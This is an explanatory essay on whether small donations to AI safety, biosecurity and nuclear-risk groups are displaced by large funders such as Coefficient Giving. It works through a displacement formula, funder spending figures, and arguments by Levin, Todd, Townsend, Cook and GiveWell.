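# Small donations to existential-risk work alongside major funders: displacement, and where individuals add value

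## The claim that small donations only replace large ones, and who the large funders are

Existential risks are threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Global catastrophic risks are a broader class, covering any disaster that could do serious damage worldwide. Charities and research groups work on several of these, chiefly advanced AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. In AI especially, a handful of very large funders provide most of the money. Many people with less to give have concluded that a small gift merely replaces money a large funder would have given anyway.

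Suppose someone gives $1,000 to an AI safety group, meaning one that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and a single foundation provides most of the group's budget. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, is a real example. It announced more than $30 million in funding commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Most of that seems to be one grant of $28.7 million over three years, whose text appears in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. The grant came from Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

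When a grant of that kind comes up for renewal, the foundation reviews the group's plans, savings and other income before deciding how much to give next. If the group needs $10 million for the coming year and already has the donor's $1,000, the foundation can give $9,999,000. The group then has the same budget it would have had without the donation, and the foundation has $1,000 left for something else.

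### What funging means

Donors call this funging, from "fungible", meaning interchangeable. One donor's gift leads another donor to give less to the same recipient and use the money elsewhere. The displacement share, written *f*, is the fraction of the gift that the other funder offsets by giving less. In the example, *f* is 1. If the foundation had cut its grant by only $400, *f* would be 0.4 and the group would be $600 better off. If the foundation ignored the gift, *f* would be 0, and if the gift persuaded the foundation to give more, *f* would be negative.

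A small donation can also displace a large donor's money in a later year. Open Philanthropy had discussed a policy called splitting, in which a large donor promises to fill only a fixed percentage of a charity's funding gap each year, so that every dollar from a small donor should raise the charity's income by a full dollar. Carl Shulman (2016) objected in *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* that an unfilled gap often carries over to the next year. A small donor's gift this year then reduces the gap that the large donor faces next year, which brings back some of the displacement.

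A small gift can displace a large funder's money even if the funder would usually overlook it. Suppose a grantmaker rounds an organization's other income to the nearest $25,000. An extra $1,000 usually makes no difference, but about one time in twenty-five it raises the rounded figure and the grant drops by $25,000. The average displacement is therefore the same as if the grantmaker had counted every dollar. *f* would be lower if the grantmaker didn't look at other income at all.

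### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that a donation "just funges" might mean that the recipient gains nothing, that the gift does no good, or that the gift does less good than the same money would have done elsewhere. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Whether the recipient gains anything depends only on *f*. If *f* is 1, the recipient gains nothing. The value of *f* is a fact (or a guess) about how one funder behaves towards one group, and it doesn't determine what the funder does with the money it saved.

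The gift does no good only if the saved $1,000 goes to waste, and Coefficient Giving's stated method suggests that it wouldn't. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger described a practice of equalising marginal returns, which means aiming for one more dollar to do about the same amount of good in any of the organisation's funds. Where it wouldn't, staff should move money until it does. Berger also wrote that funding still fell well short of the opportunities in the areas where Coefficient works. So the $1,000 that FAR.AI's funder saves should go to another grant near the bottom of its list of things worth funding. The donor has paid for that grant instead, without choosing it.

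The claim comes closest to being true when the money a large funder saves sits idle. Luke Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, wrote that Coefficient had so few people to investigate grants that hiring one fewer usually left millions of dollars in an account for another year. That delay matters to a donor who expects powerful AI within a few years. *Calculating how much small donors funge with money that will never be spent* models how the whole community spends more slowly when a small gift spares a slower-spending funder from paying now. The worry has lost some force since Muehlhauser wrote in May 2026. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it shortened its investigations and committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in August alone. But staff time was still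 its main constraint, so some money presumably still sits idle.

A donor has to act on the remaining claim, that the gift does less good than another would, and this depends on the donor's own opinion of the alternatives. A donor who thinks FAR.AI is about as good as the foundation's least valuable grant loses almost nothing by displacement, but one who thinks it is twice as good loses half the value of the gift if *f* is 1. Giving to a group that no foundation would fund avoids displacement, but the foundations may have stayed away because the group is weak.

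### Levin's reply

In December 2024 Trevor Levin, then a grantmaker on Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, published a reply to what he called the "semi-popular belief" that donations in this field merely funge with those of major donors. He was writing in a personal capacity, and he mentioned that several senior colleagues had argued with him about it. His readers were people already worried about AI who wanted to know where their money could help. He named four kinds of work:

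- work that would do less good if the major funders paid for it, or for most of it, or that would gain in health and independence from a wider range of donors;
- work that major funders cannot find, evaluate or pay for quickly enough, such as urgent events, individual projects and career changes;
- work where the law restricts the size of a donation, such as political campaigns, political action committees and donor networks;
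- work in sub-areas that major funders have decided not to fund.

Levin did not deny that displacement happens, but he listed cases where a large funder cannot or will not pay, or where its money would do some harm. A small gift has less to displace in those cases. He had put off his own giving that year to save for a larger donation, because he kept coming across very good projects that Open Philanthropy and other funders could not support at all or could not support in time.

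His recommendation of Epoch, a research group that tracks the progress of AI, predates a large increase in its funding. He suggested it to donors who wanted something quick and tax-deductible, with small gifts going towards extra data analyses and short reports. By September 2026, Coefficient Giving staff had recommended $68 million for Epoch over three years, more than double their support over the previous four years, and Epoch was roughly tripling its capacity. The short reports may still be worth a small donor's money, but donors would need to reassess the case for Epoch given its new budget.

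His legal exception involves several types of US organisation. A 501(c)(3) is an ordinary charity under US tax law. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but it may do only limited lobbying and may not campaign for or against candidates. A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that may lobby without limit, but its donors get no deduction. A political action committee, or PAC, raises money to influence elections. A super PAC is a PAC that may accept gifts of any size but may not pass money on to candidates.

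### Why a well-backed group can still be short of money

An organisation's room for more funding is how much more money it could use about as effectively as it uses its current funding. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post, who has sometimes evaluated grants for another funder, doubted that a foundation with a billion dollars to spend would have filled all the room among the groups it likes. He named five organisations that he thought could each absorb another $10 million.

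Muehlhauser answered with several reasons why a group that Coefficient rates highly might still have a funding gap. The group may want a wider range of funders, and money from anyone other than Coefficient is scarcer. It may have uses for more money that would do some good but fall below Coefficient's bar. It may have found new room for funding soon after its last grant, when Coefficient can't investigate again every few months. Or it may be waiting in the queue. He added that Coefficient may have just approved a huge grant that few people have heard about, which should worry anyone giving on hearsay.

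This account comes from an insider who was trying to recruit grantmakers, but it supports much of what Levin said, since both men describe slowness and the need for independent money. It also gives donors a reason to ask a group about its pending applications before donating.

### The money in AI safety

Manifund, a platform where people post projects publicly and donors fund them, keeps a running list of funders. The figures below come from the November update of its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) and cover only AI safety funding.

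| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker funded mainly by Tuna and Moskovitz | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with funds of its own | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit, formerly Polaris Ventures | $30M | $100M |
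| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Organiser of grant rounds, long funded by Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $64M |
| Manifund | Public funding platform | $6M | $8M |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | Pooled fund for small grants; closed in August 2026 and succeeded by the Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M |

Coefficient accounts for about three-quarters of these seven rows' 2025 total and about three-fifths of their 2026 total. These shares are rough because many of the figures are the compiler's best guesses and some of the money may appear in two rows.

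The expected figures for 2026 are especially uncertain. The OpenAI Foundation figure is an estimate based on its statement in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by November it had published no list of them. Macroscopic's figure is a maximum for all its areas, including animal welfare. In the July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the compiler estimated about $350 million for Longview by doubling the half-year rise in a total on Longview's website. By November the estimate was $200 million, and the hiring page it came from was no longer online.

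Coefficient Giving's own accounts fit the table reasonably well, though they divide the money differently. Manifund's $409 million for 2025 is the sum of two funds' public grant lists. Coefficient puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and says it is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025 for technical AI safety alone. It also reports over $1 billion for all causes in 2025, including global health and farm animals. More than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz.

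In the same March 2026 letter, Berger warned that AI giving might not grow dramatically that year. Six months later, AI giving was on track to reach nearly three times its 2025 level. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported that the organisation was on track to give $2 billion across all causes. The chief executive could not foresee his own organisation's budget within the year, so a small donor's guess about what it will fund next year should have a wide margin of error. The planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI add to the uncertainty.

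The funders listed in separate rows also overlap. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder of SFF's main 2026 round, and Manifund puts his share at $29 million of the $63 million recommended. A group with grants from both Coefficient and SFF might therefore seem to have two independent backers while relying on Moskovitz's fortune for much of its money. Meanwhile, the LTFF, which took donations from the public, gave out $5–6 million a year until 2024 and about a fifth of that in 2025.

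### Biosecurity and nuclear risk

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity funding is growing fast from a much lower base. It reports giving $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million by September 2026. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, a rough estimate from about early 2024, put philanthropy for biosecurity in a loose sense at about $1 billion a year, most of it from the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation for things like vaccine development and disease surveillance. Only about 4% came from funders linked to effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, but the author thought these funders probably supplied more than 80% of philanthropic money aimed specifically at globally catastrophic outbreaks. The estimate took at most 40 hours and could easily be off by a factor of two or three. If it is even roughly right,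 work on such outbreaks depends on a few funders, much as AI safety does.

Work on nuclear risk has even less funding. The field's total fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021, according to data quoted in *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues in 2025?*, a forecasting question. The MacArthur Foundation, once the largest funder, decided in 2020 to leave the field, and Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* describes its money as never fully replaced. Carnegie Corporation of New York, which calls itself the largest remaining philanthropic funder, has given just over $160 million in four decades, before adjusting for inflation. Coefficient committed as much in 2026 to a single new AI safety organisation, Resolution. Carnegie's latest grants, announced in *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026), went to twenty groups.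 A consortium that Carnegie organised with Longview and others received nearly 500 applications to its first open call. It awarded $5.4 million, about 8% of what it would have taken to fund promising proposals worth more than $68 million, according to Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*.

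## What a displaced dollar is worth

When a foundation trims a grant because of someone's gift, part of the gift may still help the recipient, and the rest pays for whatever the foundation does with the money it saved. To compare two possible gifts, a donor has to count both parts:

> value per dollar = (1 − *f*) · *v* + *f* · *s* · *w*

If the displacement share is *f*, the recipient keeps 1 − *f* of each donated dollar. Its marginal value, *v*, is the good it does with one more dollar. The foundation spends a fraction *s* of the freed money in time to matter, and each dollar it spends does *w* of good. The formula includes *s* because money can come too late. For a donor worried about advanced AI, a grant made after the dangerous systems arrive may be worth nothing.

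### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, an extra dollar does 10 units of good at the recipient and 6 at the foundation's next-best grant, and the foundation spends 80% of its freed money in time. A freed dollar is then worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 units.

| Displacement share (*f*) | Good done at the recipient | Good done by the freed money | Total per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 15 | −2.4 | 12.6 |
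| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Suppose the donor also knows a group that no foundation will fund, where *f* is 0 and *v* is 7. A gift there does 7 units of good, less than the 7.4 from the half-displaced gift, even though the unfunded group gains the whole dollar. The unfunded group is the better choice only if *f* at the first group is above about 0.58.

The loss from displacement is *f* · (*v* − *s* · *w*) per dollar. The loss becomes a gain if the foundation's next grant happens soon and is sufficiently better than the donor's choice. In 2016, Shulman thought that displacing donations to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets, could easily produce such a gain. Good Ventures might eventually give away ten billion dollars or more, and he suspected that its last dollars had a good chance of doing more good than bednets, for example through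 scientific research or politics.

His arithmetic on repeated displacement also looks less bleak once the value of the freed money is included. If a large donor fills half of a charity's funding gap every year and the rest of the gap carries over in full, the large donor will have cut its own giving by 50% of a small gift after one year, 75% after two and 87.5% after three, leaving the charity with an eighth of the gift as extra money. With the invented numbers above, the gift is still worth 5.45 units per dollar, more than half of what it would be worth without displacement.

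In the table's top row, each dollar donated leads the foundation to add fifty cents, so the recipient gets $1.50 and does 15 units of good with it. The foundation's fifty cents would have done 2.4 units of good elsewhere, so the net gain from the donor's dollar is 12.6 units.

GiveWell, which researches global health charities, makes the same subtraction. Its *Revisiting leverage* (2018) describes a charity that spends $5,000 on magic pills, which leads a government to spend another $5,000 handing them out. The pills save 1,000 lives, but the government would otherwise have saved 250 lives with its money. GiveWell credits the charity with the difference, 750 lives, at a little under $7 each. The formula gives the same answer. With *f* = −1, *v* = 0.1 lives per dollar (1,000 lives for $10,000), *w* = 0.05 and *s* = 1, each dollar the charity spends saves 0.15 lives, or 750 lives for its $5,000.

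### The funder's last dollar

The foundation spends freed money on something near the bottom of its list, so *w* is its last-dollar value, the good done by the least valuable dollar it expects to spend. The foundation's most admired grants are a poor guide to *w*.

Coefficient Giving estimates how much good its last dollar in global health and wellbeing does, and calls this its bar. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) reports that the bar has fallen from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. At the new bar, a dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, or must buy years of healthy life at $100 each. Seven months earlier, in *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), Coefficient had expected a bar of about 2,000x for the year. By the funder's own estimate, the value of a freed global health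 dollar had roughly halved in those seven months.

Those estimates are rough, even in a field where researchers can count deaths. In 2025, Coefficient and GiveWell compared their methods on a sample of Coefficient's grants, and their estimates differed by a factor of about three. In 2022, on a different sample, they differed by a factor of 1.27. AI safety has no similar count of lives saved, so a donor choosing a value for *w* there relies mostly on judgement.

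*w* also depends heavily on whose money the gift frees. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* gives estimates for a programme that protects children from malaria during the rainy season. GiveWell estimated a 20% chance in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and a 65% chance in Togo that one of the two big international malaria funders would step in if GiveWell didn't pay. It estimated that money from one of them, the Global Fund, would otherwise do about 14% as much good as the programme. If that figure held for both funders, and *f* were the chance of replacement, a dollar would keep about 83% of its value in Sokoto and 44% in Togo. When a reader asked where the percentages came from, a GiveWell staff member said they were "necessarily subjective guesses".

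In Togo, displacement greatly reduces the value of a donation because GiveWell thinks the other funder's alternatives are much worse. A donor to an AI safety group usually displaces money from a foundation that is concerned with the same problem and has chosen its grants with some care, so the freed money should do much more than 14% as much good as the original gift.

### Todd's argument

Benjamin Todd's *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact* (2021) builds on this point. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. He had come across people who doubted that their donations mattered now that large donors had committed about $50 billion to causes linked to effective altruism.

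Todd's example was the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, to which Open Philanthropy had recently given $11 million. If someone gives the center another $1,000, its budget may grow by $1,000, and the gift then does about as much good as the last $1,000 from Open Philanthropy. Otherwise, Open Philanthropy gives $1,000 less in its next round and has $1,000 for another grant in the same part of its portfolio. Todd thought that some mixture of the two was likely, and that the donor did about as much good as Open Philanthropy's marginal grants either way.

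In the formula, Todd assumes that *v* equals *w* and that *s* is 1. The two halves then add up to *w* whatever *f* is, which is useful because *f* is hard for an outsider to find out. He also found it encouraging that a small donor could get roughly the same value per dollar as a foundation staffed by professional researchers just by looking through its grants database.

It is a claim to match the foundation's marginal grants, though, and it depends on those assumptions.

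### Whether the next grant is as good

A commenter on Todd's post was more pessimistic about both possibilities. If the Berkeley group had already hired everyone worth hiring, an extra $1,000 would do much less good than the previous $1,000, or would sit in the bank and displace a later gift. If Open Philanthropy got its money back, the next grant on its list might be far worse than the ones it had made. Open Philanthropy was giving away less than 2% of its endowment a year, though it wanted to spend it all within its founders' lifetimes. The commenter took this to mean it had run out of comparable opportunities.

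Todd answered that there are no sharp cut-offs. An organisation can nearly always find a decent use for 1% more money, and when the whole community gives roughly $400 million a year, another $1,000 should do about as much good as the last $1,000 did. The commenter accepted this for global health but expected the value of extra money to fall much faster in fields that spend nearly all their money on salaries.

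Recent evidence favors Todd's side of this exchange for a gift of $1,000. Coefficient Giving now encourages its strongest AI safety grantees to plan for bigger budgets, including more computing power and higher salaries. It also expects to keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones", so it could probably put a freed dollar to decent use. It may not have staff free to investigate the grant, but that is a reason to lower *s*, and *w* can stay high.

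### Whether the donor shares the funder's values

The donor has to judge *w* by their own values. Todd assumed that the freed $1,000 would stay in Open Philanthropy's budget for longtermist work, which aims to improve the far future. But Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare, and Smith asked its chief executive about its support for shrimp welfare. Suppose a donor cares only about AI, and half of the freed money goes to areas they consider worthless. In the invented example, *w* then falls from 6 to 3, and the value of a fully displaced gift falls from 4.8 units to 2.4.

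Disagreements within AI safety have the same effect. If *f* is 1, a donor who thinks most funded technical research is useless and gives to one of the few groups they consider an exception loses almost all of the gift's value. But a donor who trusts Coefficient's researchers more than their own reading should set *w* close to *v*, or above it.

### Whether the money gets spent

In November 2021 a critic published a "red team" reply, a deliberate attack on Todd's argument. The critic asked why donors should think a cause is a good idea if Open Philanthropy hasn't funded it, and why they should add more if it has. Todd's answer to the second question was that Open Philanthropy would spend the freed money on something else, but the critic doubted that it would.

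What a displaced dollar is worth depends on how a foundation decides when to stop giving. If Open Philanthropy gives away a fixed sum each year, a freed $1,000 goes to another grant, and Todd is right. If it funds everything above a fixed standard, it has already funded every grant that qualifies, so the $1,000 stays in the bank. The critic thought it most likely that Open Philanthropy funded every very good project it had time to evaluate. More money would then change nothing, because staff wouldn't find the next project any faster. In the extreme case, a donation to a malaria charity would only leave Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, with more money.

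Todd replied that the standard changes, because a foundation that means to give away its whole fortune sets it by the value of the last dollar it will ever spend. More money therefore lowers the standard slightly and raises total giving over the years. In his hypothetical example, the first $1 billion spent on a problem does $1,000 of good per dollar, the next $10 billion does $100 per dollar, and the next $100 billion does $10. Donors with $10 billion do an average of $190 of good per dollar. If small donors add $1 million, it does $100 of good per dollar, which is well below the average but the same as the large donors' last dollars.

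The reply answers the fixed-standard objection if the foundation does intend to spend everything. It is a weaker answer to the staff shortage, because it means only that the money will eventually be spent. Another reader suggested that a small donor could treat this as saving, with Open Philanthropy holding the money until good projects were short of funds again. The critic answered that the donor would then have to trust Moskovitz to give away his fortune and the foundation to keep values the donor still shared.

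Todd had said that Open Philanthropy was holding back partly because it expected to find much better opportunities in the coming years. A commenter found this highly implausible for AI safety. The commenter argued that if someone might build a system as capable as people by 2060, there was limited time to influence the outcome, and research on controlling such a system would not become ten times easier in a few years. Private spending on AI research was also growing by 27% a year. A donor who agrees should treat money spent in twenty years as close to worthless, even if the foundation sincerely intends to spend it.

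### Townsend's longtermist version

In *The value of small donations from a longtermist perspective* (2022), Michael Townsend instead started from a benchmark that readers already accepted: GiveWell's best charities save a life for about $5,000. He argued that people who care mostly about the far future could do at least as well per dollar, and probably much better. Townsend worked at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give a share of their income.

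They could give to the same charities and save the same lives. They could also support work on climate change, which has both near-term and long-term benefits. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, had estimated that one climate group saved a life for about $5,600. Townsend suspected that this was too optimistic, although the estimate left out all the long-term benefits. Or they could pay for work on existential risk. In Townsend's very loose calculation, $5 billion lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe by 0.01%. If 100 trillion future lives are at stake, each one costs 50 cents to save. The result depends almost entirely on guesses, and Townsend told readers to treat the estimates of what risk reduction costs as gut feelings.

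Displacement doesn't weaken this argument much. As long as *f* is between 0 and 1, the value of a gift lies between *v* and *s* · *w*, so if both are better than saving a life for $5,000, the gift is too. This is a good reason to donate rather than buy a new kitchen, which was the comparison Townsend had in mind, but it doesn't help much with choosing between two AI safety groups.

Townsend addressed displacement in an appendix. Open Philanthropy's global health team aimed to equalise marginal returns across years as well as across its portfolios. If it succeeded, money moved from one charity to another, or from this year to the next, would do the same good, so displacement could only do harm if the foundation had made a mistake. Townsend was less sure of this point, and rightly so, because a foundation can only equalise value across years using its own forecasts. A donor who expects powerful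 AI sooner than the foundation does will think that the foundation is saving too much for later, and that a gift loses some of its value when it lets the foundation save more.

Townsend's own examples show how long the delay can be and how much plans can change. GiveWell had just carried $110 million over into later years because Open Philanthropy had given so much, so some donors' 2021 gifts would do good only after GiveWell had spent that reserve. He found it reassuring that Open Philanthropy planned to give about $500 million a year in 2022 and 2023 whatever small donors did. But in October 2023, after its assets had fallen, Open Philanthropy committed $300 million over three years.

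### Cook's model of money that comes too late

*Calculating how much small donors funge with money that will never be spent*, by Tristan Cook, quantifies the delay. Its model assumes that a funder's money is of no use once artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, because the world will have either become very rich or ended. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

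A large funder makes sure that a certain kind of charity is fully funded every year. A small donor's dollar to one of these charities therefore frees a whole dollar, and the funder keeps it for equally good charities in future. In the formula, *f* is 1 and *w* equals *v*. The funder spends the same share of its original fortune every year. Call that share *r*. (Cook's own letter for it is *f*, which would cause confusion.) If AGI arrives after *t* years, the funder has by then spent *r* × *t* of its fortune, or all of it if *r* × *t* is more than 1. Cook treats the freed dollar like any other dollar in the pot, so the gift is worth

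> *v* · min(*r* · *t*, 1)

and the second factor is *s*. If a funder spends 5% of its original fortune each year and AGI arrives in eight years, *s* is 0.4 and the gift does 40% of the good the donor expected.

Nobody knows *r* or *t*, so Cook used a range of values for each. The funder was Open Philanthropy's global health programme, which had said in July 2022 that its best strategy was to spend 8–10% of the relevant assets each year. Cook guessed from public figures that it had been spending 2–5%, and gave it only about a 20% chance of reaching that rate. The dates for AGI came from Metaculus, a forecasting site, which then gave a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2039. With these inputs, a gift to one of GiveWell's top charities was worth 55% of its face value. With shorter timelines (25% by 2027 and 50% by 2030), it was worth about 35%.

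The practical advice was to give to charities just below the large funder's bar. GiveWell's recommendations were then about seven or eight times as good as giving cash to poor people. If a displaced gift keeps 55% of its value, it is worth only about four times as much as cash. A small donor would do better to support a charity five to seven times as good as cash, because the large funder wouldn't have funded it and so has no grant to cut in response.

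Cook was confident that the effect was real but thought it was probably smaller than the model suggested. One reason is that the world may change slowly after AGI arrives, which would give the funder time to spend its remaining money. When a reader pointed this out, Cook added a chance of slow change to the model, and the result rose by about five percentage points. The model also makes the strong assumption of full displacement. If the funder takes back only half of the gift, the 55% becomes 77.5%, because the charity keeps the other half at full value.

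These percentages describe global health spending in about 2022, judged against forecasts from the same period. They don't apply to AI safety, where *r* and *w* are different and a funder has a reason to spend before AGI arrives. Cook acknowledged that the model keeps the funder's strategy fixed, and Coefficient Giving has changed its strategy a great deal since.

### What faster spending does to *s*

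The change is largest in the programme Cook modelled. For 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, nearly as much as it had committed over the previous decade. It called this a one-off surge and made it mainly because it expected Good Ventures and other donors to have far more money later. Another reason was the chance that advanced AI would make the world so much richer that global health charities would need less, which is close to Cook's assumption about money after AGI. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports total grants of $418 million for 2025 and forecasts about $1 billion or more for 2026.

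Faster spending raises *s*, but it also lowers *w* by using up the best opportunities. When Coefficient halved its bar, a freed dollar would have kept its value only if *s* had doubled, say from 0.5 to 1. A direct gift has also become less valuable, because GiveWell lowered its bar from eight times its benchmark to six. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) argues that people who give thousands of dollars a year needn't change anything, since six times the benchmark is still among the best value they can get. Its author, who discloses running another global health fund, thinks the news matters far more to people who give millions.

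In AI safety, Coefficient is spending much faster, with its commitments on track to nearly triple in a year, which raises *s*. But the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking also expects transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) sooner than before, perhaps within a few years, which would lower *s*. In Cook's model, these effects can cancel out. A funder that spends 4% of its fortune a year will spend 60% of it if transformative AI is 15 years away. If the funder triples its rate to 12%, it will still spend 60% if transformative AI is five years away, but only 36% if it is three years away.

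The true rate is hard to estimate because the fortune has been growing too. Good Ventures' assets rose by about half between the end of 2023 and December 2025, according to Coefficient Giving. Its spending grew faster over roughly the same period. Coefficient Giving increased its total giving by more than 50% in 2025 alone and is on track to roughly double that total in 2026. Cari Tuna said in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that she and Moskovitz were approaching "a spend-down rate". So *r* has probably risen well above the 2–5% that Cook guessed for the past, though outsiders can't tell how far.

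She also gave an example of a willing funder moving slowly. Coefficient first identified lead poisoning as a possible focus in 2019, then waited for more research, and she wishes it had acted sooner. A similar delay in AI safety could use up most of the time that a donor with short timelines thinks is left.

Even a prompt grant takes time to turn into work. Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. Its staff recently recommended a two-year grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical AI safety group. If a small gift frees $1,000 of a major funder's money now, and that money goes into a similar grant next spring, some of it will pay salaries in 2029.

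## How large funders respond to other people's gifts

The displacement share depends on how a large funder sizes its grants. Suppose a research group needs $1 million for next year. Small donors will give it $300,000, and one foundation may add to that. Then another donor gives $10,000 before the foundation decides.

| The foundation's rule | Grant without the gift | Grant with the gift | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
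| Fill whatever gap remains | $700,000 | $690,000 | 1 |
| Give a fixed sum decided in advance | $500,000 | $500,000 | 0 |
| Fill the gap, but never give more than half of the group's income | $300,000 | $310,000 | −1 |
| Match outside money dollar for dollar, up to $500,000 | $300,000 | $310,000 | −1 |

Under the limit of half, a new gift attracts more money from the foundation only until outside donors have given half of what the group needs. Past that point, *f* jumps from −1 to 1. If small donors had already given $600,000, the limit would have let the foundation fill the remaining $400,000, and the new gift would have reduced its grant by $10,000. The value of *f* also depends on what the foundation takes half of. Half of a planned $1 million budget is $500,000 however much other people give, which makes *f* 0.

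Under the matching rule, *f* rises to 0 when the match reaches its limit. It is also 0 if the foundation would have given the matching money anyway.

A gift can also arrive after the foundation has set its grant. The group then keeps the whole $10,000 this year, but the foundation may see the unspent money at the next renewal and give $10,000 less. In that case *f* is still 1, but the displacement happens a year later. If the group has already spent the money on extra work, the foundation has no savings to deduct and *f* may stay at 0. A donor who thinks there is a 30% chance of a full deduction next year should use an *f* of 0.3.

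### The giver's dilemma

A funder that fills gaps gives other donors a reason to hide their plans. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, described the problem in GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014). Alice and Bob want to support the same charity, and each is willing to close its whole funding gap. If either learns that the other is going to do it, they can spend their own money on something else.

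To illustrate the incentives, suppose a charity has a funding gap of $100,000. Alice and Bob have $100,000 each, and both think that closing the gap would do 10 units of good. Each has a second-choice charity, where $100,000 would do 6 units of good by their own values and none by the other's. If both are open about their plans, they split the gap and give the rest to their second choices. If only one is open, that person closes the gap alone. If both hide their plans, each waits for the other, the gap stays open, and all the money goes to their second choices.

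| | Bob is open | Bob hides his plans |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice is open** | Alice 13, Bob 13 | Alice 10, Bob 16 |
| **Alice hides her plans** | Alice 16, Bob 10 | Alice 6, Bob 6 |

As long as Bob is open about his plans, Alice gains 3 units by hiding hers, and Bob has the same incentive. If both hide their plans, they get 6 units each, the worst result in the table. Alice would still close the gap alone if she were sure that Bob wouldn't, since she would get 10 units instead of 6. So each has a reason to hold out longer than the other, as in a game of chicken.

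Alice and Bob conflict because they disagree about second choices. Michelle Hutchinson, commenting on the post, suggested that donors with similar values could fund the first charity and then choose the next best one together. If Alice valued Bob's second choice as much as her own, she would get 16 units whether she, Bob, or both of them closed the gap, so they would only have to make sure it was closed.

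Karnofsky's ideal was for the two donors, Alice and Bob, to be honest and give half each. GiveWell had to find something similar for thousands of donors and one foundation, Good Ventures, which planned to give somewhat more than all the individuals combined. If Good Ventures had waited until the end of the December giving season, it could have topped up every recommended charity to GiveWell's target. A donor's choice between two charities would then have made no difference, because Good Ventures would have moved its money to compensate. To avoid this, GiveWell and Good Ventures decided on the grants and announced them before the season began.

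GiveWell admitted that a gift might still lower Good Ventures' grant to the same charity a year later. It thought the link was weak, because circumstances change a lot from year to year and Good Ventures usually gave round numbers. For avoiding displacement, a gift made just after the announcement is safer than one made in the spring, which a reader had asked about. Spring looks like a poor time under this system because it leaves GiveWell months to count the gift before recommending the next grant.

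GiveWell had more difficulty with a single large donor, who said privately that they planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI could make good use of $6.3 million at most, while the donor put the limit at $8.3 million. If GiveWell had fully accounted for the planned gift, it would have directed $1 million less to SCI, leaving the charity with about $6.3 million in total. If the donor had kept quiet and given at the end of the giving season, SCI would have received about $7.3 million.

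GiveWell set its target at the midpoint, $6.8 million, so the donor's *f* was 0.5. If the donor had said nothing, it would have been 0. GiveWell's target therefore penalized the donor for being honest, though half as much as a strict gap-filler would have.

### Splitting and its replacement

In 2015 GiveWell's top charities could use far more money. Good Ventures could have given them anything from nothing to over $100 million, and it asked GiveWell to recommend an amount. Karnofsky considered three approaches in GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015). Good Ventures could wait until February and fill the remaining gaps, but people would eventually realise that their gifts only reduced its grants. It could match individual donations, but the public would then decide how much Good Ventures spent and where. GiveWell chose the third approach, splitting, in which Good Ventures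 would pay what seemed its fair share.

GiveWell considered $24.9 million of the gaps so important that Good Ventures should close them completely. It also added up a wider set of gaps that would appeal to individual donors and beat the benchmark of giving cash to very poor people. Good Ventures would give the larger of $24.9 million and half the wider total. That half was about $44.4 million, so GiveWell recommended that amount and allocated it to gaps in order of priority. It announced the figure along with its advice to the public, so a gift that winter had an *f* of about 0 for the year. Shulman's objection about gaps that carry over still applied to later years.

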